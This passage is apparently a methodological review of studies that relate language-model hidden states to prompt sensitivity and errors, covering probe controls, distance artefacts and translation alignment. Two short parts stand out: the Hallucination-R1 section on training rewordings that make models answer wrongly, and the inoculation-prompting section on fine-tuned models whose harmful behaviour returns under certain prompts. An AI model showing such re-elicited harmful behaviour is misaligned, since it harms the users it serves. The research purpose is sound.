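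*Structured but Silent* (2026) made comparisons of this kind for probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right on all three of its labels for 94% of requests, but a classifier that counted short word sequences managed 86%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the best of three text-only baselines to 39%. The ordinary test therefore made the probe look better in absolute terms, while the misleading one gave much stronger evidence that it used more than surface wording. These probes did not predict errors, but error probes face the same problem. A word-count classifier also has blind spots, because it ignores most of the context, so an error probe should beat a strong sentence encoder too. (Comparing probes with the model's token probabilities is a separate test, which a later section covers.)

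Researchers can check the procedure by training a probe on shuffled labels. The probe should score an AUROC of about 0.5 on held-back questions, and a consistently higher score points to a mistake such as tuning the probe on the test set. A probe can score well by chance on one shuffle, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the process ten times and averages the results. This check can't show whether the real probe used the topic, because shuffling also breaks the link between topic and label.

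Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a stricter test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

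| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large neural network can memorise almost any labelling. The control also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Choosing a layer by accuracy alone may therefore favour the one from which words are easiest to identify.

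An error probe that recognises difficult topics could be highly selective and still add nothing to a TF-IDF classifier. High selectivity is therefore not enough to conclude that hidden states encode errors, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it to indicate that they encode the probed property.

Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with prompts to the language model itself, and scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, yet the method ranked best on the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Hidden states contain the word's identity, so a high control score partly reflects them too.

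*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed in activation patching. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

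The same design would suit paired prompts. A researcher could shuffle output differences only among pairs with similar edit sizes. This would leave the edit-size artefact almost intact but remove any other link between activation distance and output difference. To show a link beyond edit size, activation distance would have to correlate more strongly with the real output differences than with the shuffled ones.

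### Keeping versions of a question together

Another false result can arise when rewordings of one question end up in both the training and the test data. Suppose a dataset contains five versions of each question and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the prompts to training. The chance that a test prompt has at least one other version of its question in training is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Two versions of a question usually get the same label (at least 77% of the time for the models in Faghih and colleagues' results above), so a probe that identified each question could just repeat its label from training.

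Shuffling labels prompt by prompt doesn't reveal whether a probe is recognising the question, because versions of the same question then get unrelated labels. A version of Hewitt and Liang's control would reveal it if each question received one random label shared by all its versions. Putting all versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split prevents the problem. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), for example, each physics problem comes as a family of four prompts with the same correct answer, so all four belong on the same side. Confidence intervals should also treat each family as one unit, since its four prompts are not independent observations.

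Training and test sets grouped by question can still share topics. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025) shows that topic can also hide a real link. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues wrote right and wrong answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct process them. One of their scores measures how widely the hidden states of a text spread out. For the smallest errors, its AUROC was 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on history and 0.51 on counting. With all three topics together it was 0.56, because topic affected the score more than the errors did.

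Yeats and colleagues then compared each response with copies in which they had changed the answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. This raised the combined AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96, which is higher than the score for any single subject, so the method did more than remove differences between subjects. When the original answer is slightly off, one of the altered copies may contain the right answer, which could make the comparison unusually easy. They also reported the result from the best of 32 layers and did not use a separate dataset to choose that layer.

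### Artefacts of the distance itself

Some false patterns come from how researchers calculate distance. Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, which increases the Euclidean distance between them even if the angle stays the same. For example, two states with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 6.3 apart if both have length 10 and 63 apart if both have length 100.

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured distances between prompts across the layers of language models, using meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens. Euclidean distance generally grew with depth for all of them, mainly because the vectors got longer. Since this happened even with random tokens, the growth is not evidence that the model is separating meanings. Differences between topics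 became visible when the study used centred cosine distance, which subtracts the average hidden state before comparing angles.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) supports this explanation. The average cosine similarity between different prompts stayed roughly constant across layers (excluding the last), at about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models tested and 0.8 in a Pythia model, so changing angles could not explain why the distances grew. Growing Euclidean distances alone therefore don't establish Liu and Chu's claim that models push rewordings apart from layer to layer. Growth shared by all prompts matters less when comparing pairs within one layer.

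Discarding vector length can make predictions worse, because length sometimes carries information. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer is correct from how its hidden states move between layers and over time. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity sharply lowered the method's scores on the Qwen3 reasoning models, in some cases to below chance. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, cosine similarity sometimes did as well or better.

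*Beyond Scalars* (2026) proposes weighting the difference between two hidden states by its effect on the output. The method multiplies the difference by the matrix of token vectors and measures the length of the result. At the last layer, this length is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of logits. It excludes differences that affect no token, but it includes equal shifts in all logits, which leave the probabilities unchanged. At earlier layers, the weights may be wrong because later layers transform the difference before it reaches the output.

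Cosine distance can make even unrelated prompts look alike, because hidden states often cluster around one shared direction. In Pythia, the average cosine similarity is 0.8. Suppose that three hidden states are a = (10, 1), b = (10, −1) and c = (10, 3), and that the average over many prompts is (10, 0). Then a seems almost equally close to b and c, with cosine similarities of 0.980 and 0.982. After subtracting the average from each state, the similarities are −1 and 1. The subtraction doesn't change Euclidean distance, because it shifts every vector by the same amount.

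The average depends on which prompts are included, so researchers should calculate it on data outside the test set. Subtracting the average may also not remove enough. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) finds an ordering by meaning in some layers only after removing the directions in which hidden states vary most. But the model may use some of these directions to choose its answer, so studies should report results with and without such corrections.

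Prompts of different lengths raise a further difficulty, because their tokens don't line up. Many researchers average the hidden states over all positions, but Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this makes longer texts look more similar whatever they contain. They model each hidden state as a shared vector plus random noise. Averaging preserves the shared vector and cancels much of the noise, so for texts of m and n tokens the expected cosine similarity is about

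1 / √[(1 + ρ/m) × (1 + ρ/n)]

where ρ is the average squared length of the noise divided by that of the shared vector. In their simulation ρ was about 41. By the formula, two unrelated 10-token texts would then have a similarity of about 0.20, and two unrelated 100-token texts about 0.71.

In Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two texts' lengths explained 23% of the variance in measured similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German. In four code models, it explained 52–75% of the variance in measured similarity between Python programs and their versions in other languages. Mitra and Kumar suggest that Python looks close to other languages because its programs are short, but their own formula gives shorter texts lower similarity, so something else must contribute. They recommend CKA on matched tokens instead, which requires texts that share some tokens. With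 that measure, length explained less than 1% of the variance for the translations.

Reading only the last token avoids averaging but may not remove the effect of length. In CLIP, a model that matches captions with images, length explained 21% of the variance in similarity when Mitra and Kumar used the final token and less than 1% when they averaged. Other studies choose positions that are easier to compare. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrites computer code so that it splits into different tokens, then compares the last token of each altered stretch. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds the same marker, which opens the model's reasoning, to English and Korean versions of a question and compares the hidden states at that marker, though the text before it can still differ in length.

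### A checklist for judging a study

- Does the study predict changed answers, or errors according to an answer key?
- Does the distance still predict the outcome among pairs of equal edit size, and how much noise in the edit-size measure would make the result vanish?
- Does the distance or probe beat prompt length, a TF-IDF classifier and a good sentence encoder on the same test data?
- Do an untrained copy and a different trained model give weaker results?
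- Do all versions of a question stay on one side of the split, and does the result hold on new topics?
- Did the researchers choose the layer, token position and distance measure without using the test data?
- Does the result hold for both Euclidean and centred cosine distance, and for prompts with equal numbers of tokens?
- Does the distance or probe beat the model's own token probabilities?

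## Distances between rewordings of the same prompt

Liu and Chu recorded hidden states and outputs for many rewordings in 11 models. These data are enough to correlate activation distance with output difference across individual pairs of rewordings, but Liu and Chu mostly report averages over prompts and models.

### Twelve templates in eleven small models

The 11 models are three sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen1.5, and two of Llama 3.2. They range from about 0.1 billion to 4 billion parameters. Liu and Chu drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets (ARC Challenge, CommonSenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and put every question into 12 templates. They also used 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured the output as the log-probability of the correct option's letter.

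The templates change the text around a question but not the question itself. Four end in "Answer:", three end with an instruction to reply with a letter, and most of the others stop after the last option. A letter is a natural next token after "Answer:" but much less so after the text of option D. Some of the measured change in the correct letter's probability may therefore reflect how likely the model is to give any letter. The templates also put different tokens in the last position, which by itself increases the distance between the hidden states there. A template's ending can therefore affect both measurements, which is an input-similarity artefact. Comparing only the four templates that end in "Answer:" would avoid this and still leave six pairs per question.

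On ARC Challenge, the average distance in Llama3.2-3B rose from close to zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the state, was large in early layers and small in late ones. Liu and Chu's bound on the output difference, which is the distance multiplied by the gradient, rose with depth in every model and on every multiple-choice set.

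In some Pythia and GPT-2 models, the distance dropped suddenly at certain layers while the gradient jumped. Rescaling would produce this pattern. If a layer halves the length of every hidden state and the later layers compensate, the distance halves, the gradient doubles and the bound stays the same. The bound is therefore unaffected by this kind of rescaling, which makes growth in raw Euclidean distance hard to interpret.

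But the growth of the bound doesn't explain prompt sensitivity either. The output difference between two prompts is the same whichever layer the researchers examine, so a bound that rises from layer to layer may just be getting looser. Or it may rise because differences between the templates, which start out spread over many token positions, gradually reach the last one.

Liu and Chu contrast this growth with an image classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs of the same class moved closer together through most of that network, and they conclude that language models lack this clustering. But the two measurements aren't comparable. They rescaled the image vectors to length one, so no distance between them can exceed 2, while a distance of 70 can only come from vectors that weren't rescaled. A fair comparison would also include distances between different questions, because two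 versions of a question could move farther apart and still end up much closer to each other than to other questions.

They also estimated how much of the variation in logits comes from the template and how much from the question. The template contributed more in nine of the 11 models. However, a template that raised every logit equally would count as influential in this analysis without changing any probability. The different endings may again explain part of the effect.

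### Which edits move the hidden state furthest

In a second experiment, Liu and Chu made seven kinds of edit to a single starting prompt and compared the resulting distances.

| Edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Synonym, first half | "helpful" becomes "useful" |
| Synonym, second half | "correct" becomes "suitable" |
| Slight misalignment | a few added or dropped words shift later tokens |
| Strong misalignment | the closing instruction moves to the front |
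| Typing errors | neighbouring-key slips in up to three words |
| Formatting errors | extra spaces, stray punctuation, changed capitals |
| Paraphrase | GPT-5.4 replaces one to three words |

Strong misalignment gave larger distances than slight misalignment in every case. Typing errors usually moved the state further than formatting errors, which usually moved it further than paraphrases. Synonyms had more effect in the second half of the template in all three Pythia models, but in the first half in Qwen1.5-4B. The comparison between synonyms and misalignment is unusable as it stands, because the main text reports larger distances for misalignment while the appendix reports larger distances for synonyms "in all cases".

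Liu and Chu describe the edits with larger distances as more likely to cause prompt sensitivity. However, they compared the seven kinds of edit only by distance, so this conclusion assumes a link between distance and output that they did not test. Their explanation for the typing errors also suggests that edit size matters. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that larger changes to the tokens produce larger distances. If larger changes also produce larger output differences, input similarity could explain a link between distance and output. Liu and Chu could check this with the same prompts. Because they varied the number of edited words from one to three, they could also compare edits of similar size.

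### A correlation across models

Liu and Chu compare their bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, which is the closest they come to testing whether the bound predicts changed answers. A model's PromptSensiScore is the share of template pairs in which one template gets a right answer and the other a wrong one, averaged over questions. With 12 templates, the score can't exceed 0.55, because a question has the most mismatched pairs, 36 out of 66, when six templates get it right and six get it wrong.

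They averaged the bound over each model's layers and plotted it against the model's score. Within each model series, a larger bound went with a higher score. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and each series has very few models. The Llama series has only two, so a line would fit them perfectly whatever their values were. With three models, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If each of the four series were equally likely to slope up or down, all four would slope up one time in 16. Repeating the comparison on several datasets adds points to the plot, but they come from the same few models.

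The correlation is also with the bound, which depends on the gradient as well as the distance. The gradient of a token's log-probability tends to be larger when the model gives that token a low probability, as in the two-dimensional example above, where its length was one minus the probability. A model that is often unsure of the correct answer therefore tends to have large gradients, and it probably also changes its answers often. This could produce the correlation even if distances were the same in every model. The average probability of the correct letter, which can be computed without hidden states, might predict the score just as well.

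Even a solid correlation across models wouldn't show that distance predicts which answers change within a model. Suppose one model has distances of around 20 and changes 10% of its answers, while another has distances of around 40 and changes 20%. Distance correlates perfectly with sensitivity across the two, yet within each model the pairs that change their answers could have the same distances as those that don't. With 500 questions and 66 pairs of templates, there could be up to 33,000 pairs per model and dataset to test this directly. Liu and Chu report no correlation within models.

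One of their checks suggests that the bound can rank cases in the wrong order. They repeated the analysis for tokens other than the correct letter, including random digits. The bound was larger for digits than for option letters, but the actual change in log-probability was much smaller. The prompt pairs, and therefore the distances between their hidden states, were the same for both, so the larger bound for digits came entirely from the gradient.

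### What happens when the distance is set to zero

Liu and Chu also used activation patching. They ran a model on one version of a question, A, and at a chosen layer replaced its hidden state with the one from another version, B, which makes the distance between the two zero at that layer. They then compared the log-probability of the correct letter with its value in an ordinary run on B. The average differences for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge were:

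| Where they replaced the state | Difference in log-probability | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | – |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 71% |

A difference of 2.49 means the correct letter is about 12 times as probable under one version of the prompt as under the other, and a difference of 0.73 means it is about twice as probable. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice sets. Liu and Chu conclude that distance has a causal role in prompt sensitivity.

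Much of this result follows from how a language model computes its output. If they had replaced the states at every token position, the rest of the run would have been identical to the run on B, and the difference would have been exactly zero. Some difference remained, so they must have replaced only some of the states, probably just the one at the last position (they don't specify which). The later layers could then still use A's states at earlier positions. The later the replacement, the fewer layers remain in which A's text can influence the output, with none after the last. The difference should therefore shrink with depth in almost any language model, whether or not large distances cause outputs to differ.

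The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of direction. Copying B's state removes the whole difference between the two states, including whatever part of it affects the answer. The distance becomes zero at all three depths, so larger and smaller distances can't be compared. A better test would move A's state by the same distance in a random direction. If that barely changed the output, the direction of the original difference would matter rather than its size. Moving A's state part of the way towards B's would show how the output changes with distance in that direction.

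Replacing the states does help locate the difference between the prompts. The replaced states account for about a third of the output difference a quarter of the way through Qwen1.5-4B, and about 70% three quarters of the way through. This fits the idea that differences between the templates gradually move into the last position.

Liu and Chu tested many models and datasets, and simple rescaling doesn't affect their bound. But they didn't hold edit size fixed, compare their distance with one from a sentence encoder, or test whether it adds predictive information beyond the model's token probabilities. Their results are compatible with a real link between distance and output differences, but they would probably look much the same if edit size and the model's confidence explained the entire association.

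### Distances that include the answer

*Hallucination-R1* trains a model to find rewordings that cause wrong answers, whereas the 12 templates are ordinary ways of presenting a question. The researchers started with factual questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. They rewarded a second copy of the model for rewordings that led the first to answer incorrectly, provided that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged the meaning unchanged.

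The rewordings often made small models answer incorrectly. On the SimpleQuestions test set, Qwen2.5-3B answered 2,106 of 9,910 questions correctly in their original wording. A single rewording turned 40% of those answers wrong, and at least one of five rewordings did so for 87%. For GPT-5, the figures were 10% and 26%. Because every original answer was correct, each failure is both a changed answer and an error, so one dataset can test both claims about distance. It has no information about errors that persist across wordings, because it excludes every question the model got wrong in the original wording.

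The researchers placed each question and Qwen2.5-3B's answer in one text and recorded the model's hidden state at the last token, after layer 18 of 36. Rewordings that caused failures produced hidden states farther from the originals' than harmless rewordings did. The researchers describe this as drift in the response.

A distance that includes the answers partly reflects a change in the answer, so it can't predict a failure. Here the last token of the text is the last token of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly answers "Greek" to the original question but "film" to one rewording and "English" to another. For those rewordings, the distance compares the state at "Greek" with the state at a different word. A harmless rewording will usually end in the same word as the original, so its state will tend to be closer. Comparing the two answers as text would probably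 separate harmless rewordings from harmful ones about as well. A useful control would attach wrong answers by hand to the harmless rewordings. If their distances grew just as much, the measure would be detecting only the different answer, not how the model came to give it.

Of the two distances, only the one between the questions alone could be used to predict a failure before the model answers. The researchers plot it jointly with the question-and-answer distance, but they don't report whether it is larger for the rewordings that fail. Subtracting one distance from the other, as described earlier, can't show whether it is. For example, if the question-only distance averaged 0.3 in both groups, and the question-and-answer distance averaged 0.5 for failures and 0.2 for harmless rewordings, the differences would be 0.2 and −0.1. That would match the pattern they found, even though the question-only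 distance would contain no information about which rewordings will fail.

They did check whether simple features of the text explained the failures. The rewordings that failed were slightly longer and more complex on average, but the changes in word count and in the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure overlapped heavily between rewordings that failed and those that didn't. Length alone is therefore unlikely to cause the failures. The comparison doesn't control for edit size, because a rewording can replace every word and keep the same length. Some apparent failures may also come from changes of meaning. People accepted 83% of single rewordings as equivalent in a check of 100 TruthfulQA questions, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% on the full set.

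The most suggestive evidence comes from three examples examined with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer to give a rough picture of which tokens that layer favours. In these examples, the original question and its rewording gave similar preferences between the right and wrong answers until the later layers, where they diverged. If this is typical, a distance measured halfway through the network would miss most of the relevant difference. Three selected cases can't establish that, and the logit lens is less reliable at early layers, which may store information in a form that the output step doesn't decode.

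### Comparing hidden states with the text itself

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests whether activation distance predicts outputs better than textual similarity does, which neither Liu and Chu nor *Hallucination-R1* tests. Its setting is somewhat different, because it studies unwanted behaviour that a model picks up during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

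Developers can limit such behaviour with a technique described in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In the training examples, they instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they leave that instruction out when they use the model. In a toy experiment, all the training responses were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent. But the suppressed behaviour can return. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, and the prompt "You write secure code" still triggered this in models inoculated against it.

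That prompt asks for the opposite of what the training examples contained, so a prompt's meaning does not fully predict its effect. The re-elicitation study compared the hidden state just before the model's response with the states that the inoculated training context produced. Prompts whose states were closer to those from training brought the behaviour back more strongly. This held for two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Hidden-state similarity also predicted the behaviour's return better than measures of shared wording or a separate text encoder did.

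This study gives better evidence than the other two that hidden states contain predictive information beyond the text, because its comparison includes a strong control that the others lack. But it doesn't directly answer the question about rewordings. Its prompts ask for different things, it measures similarity to a training context rather than between two versions of a question, and the outcome is harmful behaviour rather than factual error. The paper also notes that its results are correlational.

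Another possible explanation is that the similarity partly reflects the output the model is about to produce, since the hidden state just before a response already contains much of what determines its first words. Comparing the similarity with the probabilities of those first words would test this. Another test would be to take the same measurements from the model before fine-tuning. If the original model's states predicted the behaviour equally well, they would just be acting as a better text encoder.

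*From Associations to Activations*, the word-association study described earlier, uses stronger baselines but compares different words rather than rewordings of the same prompt. Its eight models have 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the more informative of its two tasks, each prompt gave the model a noun and 16 candidate words, and the model chose the two most closely related to the noun. Each noun had 313 such trials, so that the candidates covered the rest of the study's 5,000 nouns. Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if the model tends to choose the same words for both. In the other task, the model freely produced five associated words, 126 times for each noun.

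The researchers then correlated several measures of similarity between nouns with the similarity of the nouns' hidden states. They subtracted the average state first so that a shared direction would not distort the results. The ranges below cover four ways of presenting the noun to the model, with results averaged over models and layers.

| What they compared with hidden-state similarity | Correlation |
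|---|---|
| Choices from a list | 0.35–0.46 |
| Free associations | 0.14–0.20 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.15–0.22 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.08–0.12 |
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.57–0.80 |

A model's hidden states matched its choices more closely than they matched word vectors, but they matched the hidden states of other models more closely still. To find out what the model's own behaviour added, the researchers predicted hidden-state similarity for held-out pairs of nouns. The text measures and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from the choices. If these averages came from a single regression, the gain would correspond to a partial correlation of about 0.2.

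A model's behaviour is linked to its hidden states in a way that is specific to that model, but after accounting for the baselines, the link is small and much weaker than the raw correlation of up to 0.46 suggests. Pairs of nouns also vary far more in similarity than two wordings of a question do, and correlations tend to be weaker over a narrower range. The study also predicts hidden states from behaviour, whereas an error detector would need to predict behaviour from hidden states. It is useful here mainly as an example of how to choose baselines.

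### The same intermediate value before different answers

A distance reduces the difference between two states to a single number. Another approach is to read something meaningful from each state, such as the answer the model seems likely to give, and compare that across rewordings. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives an example in which this second approach fails.

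Llama-3.2-3B answers 14 when asked to count how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Venkatesh phrased the instruction in five ways and used the logit lens to read the top-scoring number from the hidden state before layer 26 of 28 and again after that layer's MLP, the part that processes each token position separately.

| Phrasing | Number entering layer 26 | Number after its MLP | Answer |
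|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" version | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" version | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| List before instruction | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Simple version | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At the input to the layer, the decoded number is correct for both the original and the "how many" version, but the model answers only the "how many" version correctly. For the "tally" version, the decoded number is 8, as it is for the two versions that the model wrongly answers with 8, yet the model answers it correctly. The number decoded at this layer therefore doesn't determine the answer, even though only two layers remain.

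One likely reason is how far ahead the leading candidate was, which the favoured number alone doesn't show. The MLP in layer 26 raised the logit of the wrong answer relative to the right one by 1.75 for the original phrasing and by 1.06 for the "how many" version, but apparently only the original was close enough for this push to switch the answer.

This is a counterexample to a claim about decoded values, not distances, because Venkatesh didn't measure how far apart the hidden states were. The logit lens reduces thousands of numbers to the single top-ranked candidate, so two states that both favour 10 can be very far apart. Venkatesh also tested only one prompt per phrasing. Running each prompt with ten random seeds gave identical outputs, but this only confirms that the model was deterministic.

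Venkatesh makes the broader claim that the model represents the correct count throughout and a late computation overwrites it. Results with other delimiters support part of this. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 10, and the MLP in layer 26 pushed towards the right answer instead of the wrong one. With the original delimiter, replacing that MLP's output with its average from a different counting task changed the answer from 14 to 11, so the MLP contributes to the error, but replacing its output wasn't enough to correct it.

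The evidence that the model represents the count is weaker. Venkatesh trained probes on 13 prompts that contained 3 to 15 repetitions of the word. The probes predicted the number of repetitions almost perfectly in most layers, and still explained 93% of its variance in the last layer. But each extra repetition adds exactly one token to these prompts, so prompt length also predicts the count perfectly. The probes may have detected the position of the last token, which the model needs to track anyway, rather than a count it could have used to answer. Prompts padded to equal length would distinguish these two possibilities.

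## Distances between translations of the same question

Two rewordings in one language usually share many tokens, and those that share fewer tend to have hidden states that are further apart. Token overlap varies much less between translations. Most English–French pairs, such as "I am a cat" and "Je suis un chat", have no words in common, so the number of changed words can't explain much of why some pairs have closer hidden states than others. Names, numbers and borrowed words still overlap, especially between languages with the same script. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found that a correct answer in one language is more likely to carry over to another that shares its script.

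Translation quality and the model's skill in each language could also explain a link between distance and errors. If an English passage describes fencing as a duel and the translator picks a word that means "quarrel", the two passages differ in meaning. Their hidden states should then differ, and the model may give a different answer without having processed either passage badly. A model trained on little Hindi may process Hindi questions poorly, which could both move their hidden states away from the English ones and cause errors. Comparing questions within one language holds the model's average skill fixed, but the model may still handle the vocabulary of some questions better than that of others.

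### An alignment index for single questions

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) made this comparison within single languages in *Can you map it to English?*. They took questions that a model answers correctly in English and tested whether the model fails more often on translations whose hidden states don't match the English ones. They measured the match with the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI).

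Their example is a premise, "I am a cat", with two possible endings, "Meow!" and "Woof!". Joining the premise to each ending gives two English texts, and translating these gives two French texts, which end in "Miaou!" and "Ouaf!". At a given layer, the researchers record the hidden state at the last token of each text and calculate the cosine similarity of every English–French pair. DALI is 1 at that layer if both matched pairs (Meow with Miaou, Woof with Ouaf) are more similar than both mismatched pairs (Meow with Ouaf, Woof with Miaou). Otherwise it is 0.

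They use this yes-or-no score because hidden states crowd around a shared direction, which inflates raw cosine similarities. Comparing matched with mismatched pairs removes much of that problem. If all four vectors have length one, the similarities of the matched pairs minus those of the mismatched pairs equal

(Meow − Woof) · (Miaou − Ouaf)

where each word stands for the hidden state of the text that ends in it. DALI can be 1 only if this product is positive, so the change from one ending to the other must move the hidden state in a broadly similar direction in both languages. Anything the two English states have in common cancels out, as does anything the two French states have in common.

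However, the score does not reflect the size of the difference. An earlier draft of the paper gives an Italian example in which the matched pairs had similarities of 0.766 and 0.770 and the mismatched pairs 0.762 and 0.758. DALI is 1, although the lowest matched similarity is only 0.004 above the highest mismatched one. A question with two endings can also score 1 by chance. If the four similarities were in random order, the two matched pairs would rank highest one time in six. With four options, all four matched pairs must rank above the 12 mismatched ones, which would happen by chance one time in 1,820.

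To reduce such false positives, Ravisankar and colleagues define a strict DALI, which also requires each matched pair to be more similar than two texts in the same language with different endings, such as "I am a cat. Meow!" and "I am a cat. Woof!". The Italian example fails this test because its same-language similarities were 0.938 and 0.984. The same-language texts share their whole premise, so the strict version partly brings back the word overlap that translation had removed. In the draft, strict DALI was 0 for almost every question in the Italian example's set.

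A third score uses only the premises, without the endings. It is 1 if a premise is closer to its own translation than to any other premise in that language, and the translation is closer to the original premise than to any other premise in the original language. In a set of 900 questions, the matched pair must be closer than 1,798 mismatched pairs, so a score of 1 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

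### Differences between successes and failures

The study used three multiple-choice datasets that exist in many languages. Belebele has 900 reading-comprehension questions with four options each. XStoryCloze has 1,511 short stories with two possible endings each, and XCOPA has 500 questions about causes and effects, also with two options each. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-tuned version, and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model.

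For each language, Ravisankar and colleagues compared questions that the model answered correctly in both English and that language with questions it answered correctly only in English. They measured alignment at the layer where the largest share of all questions was aligned. This choice doesn't depend on which answers were right, so it shouldn't favour their hypothesis. They took the hidden states from the premise and endings alone, without the model's answer, so the distance can't simply reflect a changed answer, as it could in *Hallucination-R1*.

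The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each number is the percentage of aligned questions among successes minus the percentage among failures, and an asterisk marks significance at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test.

| Set and language | DALI | Strict DALI | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Spanish | 7.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Belebele, Italian | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Belebele, French | 5.1 | 6.6 | 11.9* |
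| Belebele, German | 6.8 | 4.3 | 14.4* |
| Belebele, Thai | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Belebele, Portuguese | 0.3 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Belebele, Hindi | 8.3* | 0.4 | 6.8* |
| XStoryCloze, Spanish | 3.8* | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XStoryCloze, Hindi | 3.3* | 9.5* | 2.0* |
| XCOPA, Italian | 2.1 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| XCOPA, Thai | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Nearly all the differences are positive, but only 8 of the 33 are significant, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce. This is partly because there were few failures. In French, for example, the model failed on 115 translated Belebele questions, so the DALI difference would have to reach about 8 points to be significant. All 11 DALI differences have the same sign, which makes a real link likely, although the results are not independent because the languages share the same questions. Ravisankar and colleagues report that successes were also consistently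 more aligned in the other two models.

The association between wrong answers and low alignment is weak for Llama 3.1 8B, although Ravisankar and colleagues call it strong in their abstract. The AUROC of a yes-or-no score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' alignment rates, so DALI's AUROC for predicting which translated questions fail ranges from about 0.50 for Portuguese to 0.54 for Hindi. The largest difference in the table, 14.4 points, gives an AUROC of only 0.57. This version of alignment would be nearly useless for detecting errors, though a continuous score or a combination of layers might do better.

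The earlier draft's conclusion was also more cautious. The researchers tested a Llama 3.1 model on Belebele in 81 languages, and successes had higher DALI than failures in 75 of them. They found no clear difference on XStoryCloze and XCOPA, and concluded that alignment distinguishes right from wrong answers in reading comprehension but not in tasks that require reasoning. The number of answer options didn't seem to explain this contrast, because the link on Belebele persisted when they cut its questions to three options and then to two.

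### Whether difficult questions explain the link

The comparison includes only questions the model got right in English, which removes those it can't answer in any language, except the ones it guessed correctly. Llama 3.1 8B got 177 Belebele questions wrong in English. If all of those errors were random guesses among four options, it would have guessed on 236 questions and got 59 right by luck. Guessing again in any given translation, it would get about 44 of those 59 wrong, equal to 40% of the 109 Portuguese failures. This estimate is high, since some English errors are surely not random, but many "failures of transfer" could be questions the model never understood.

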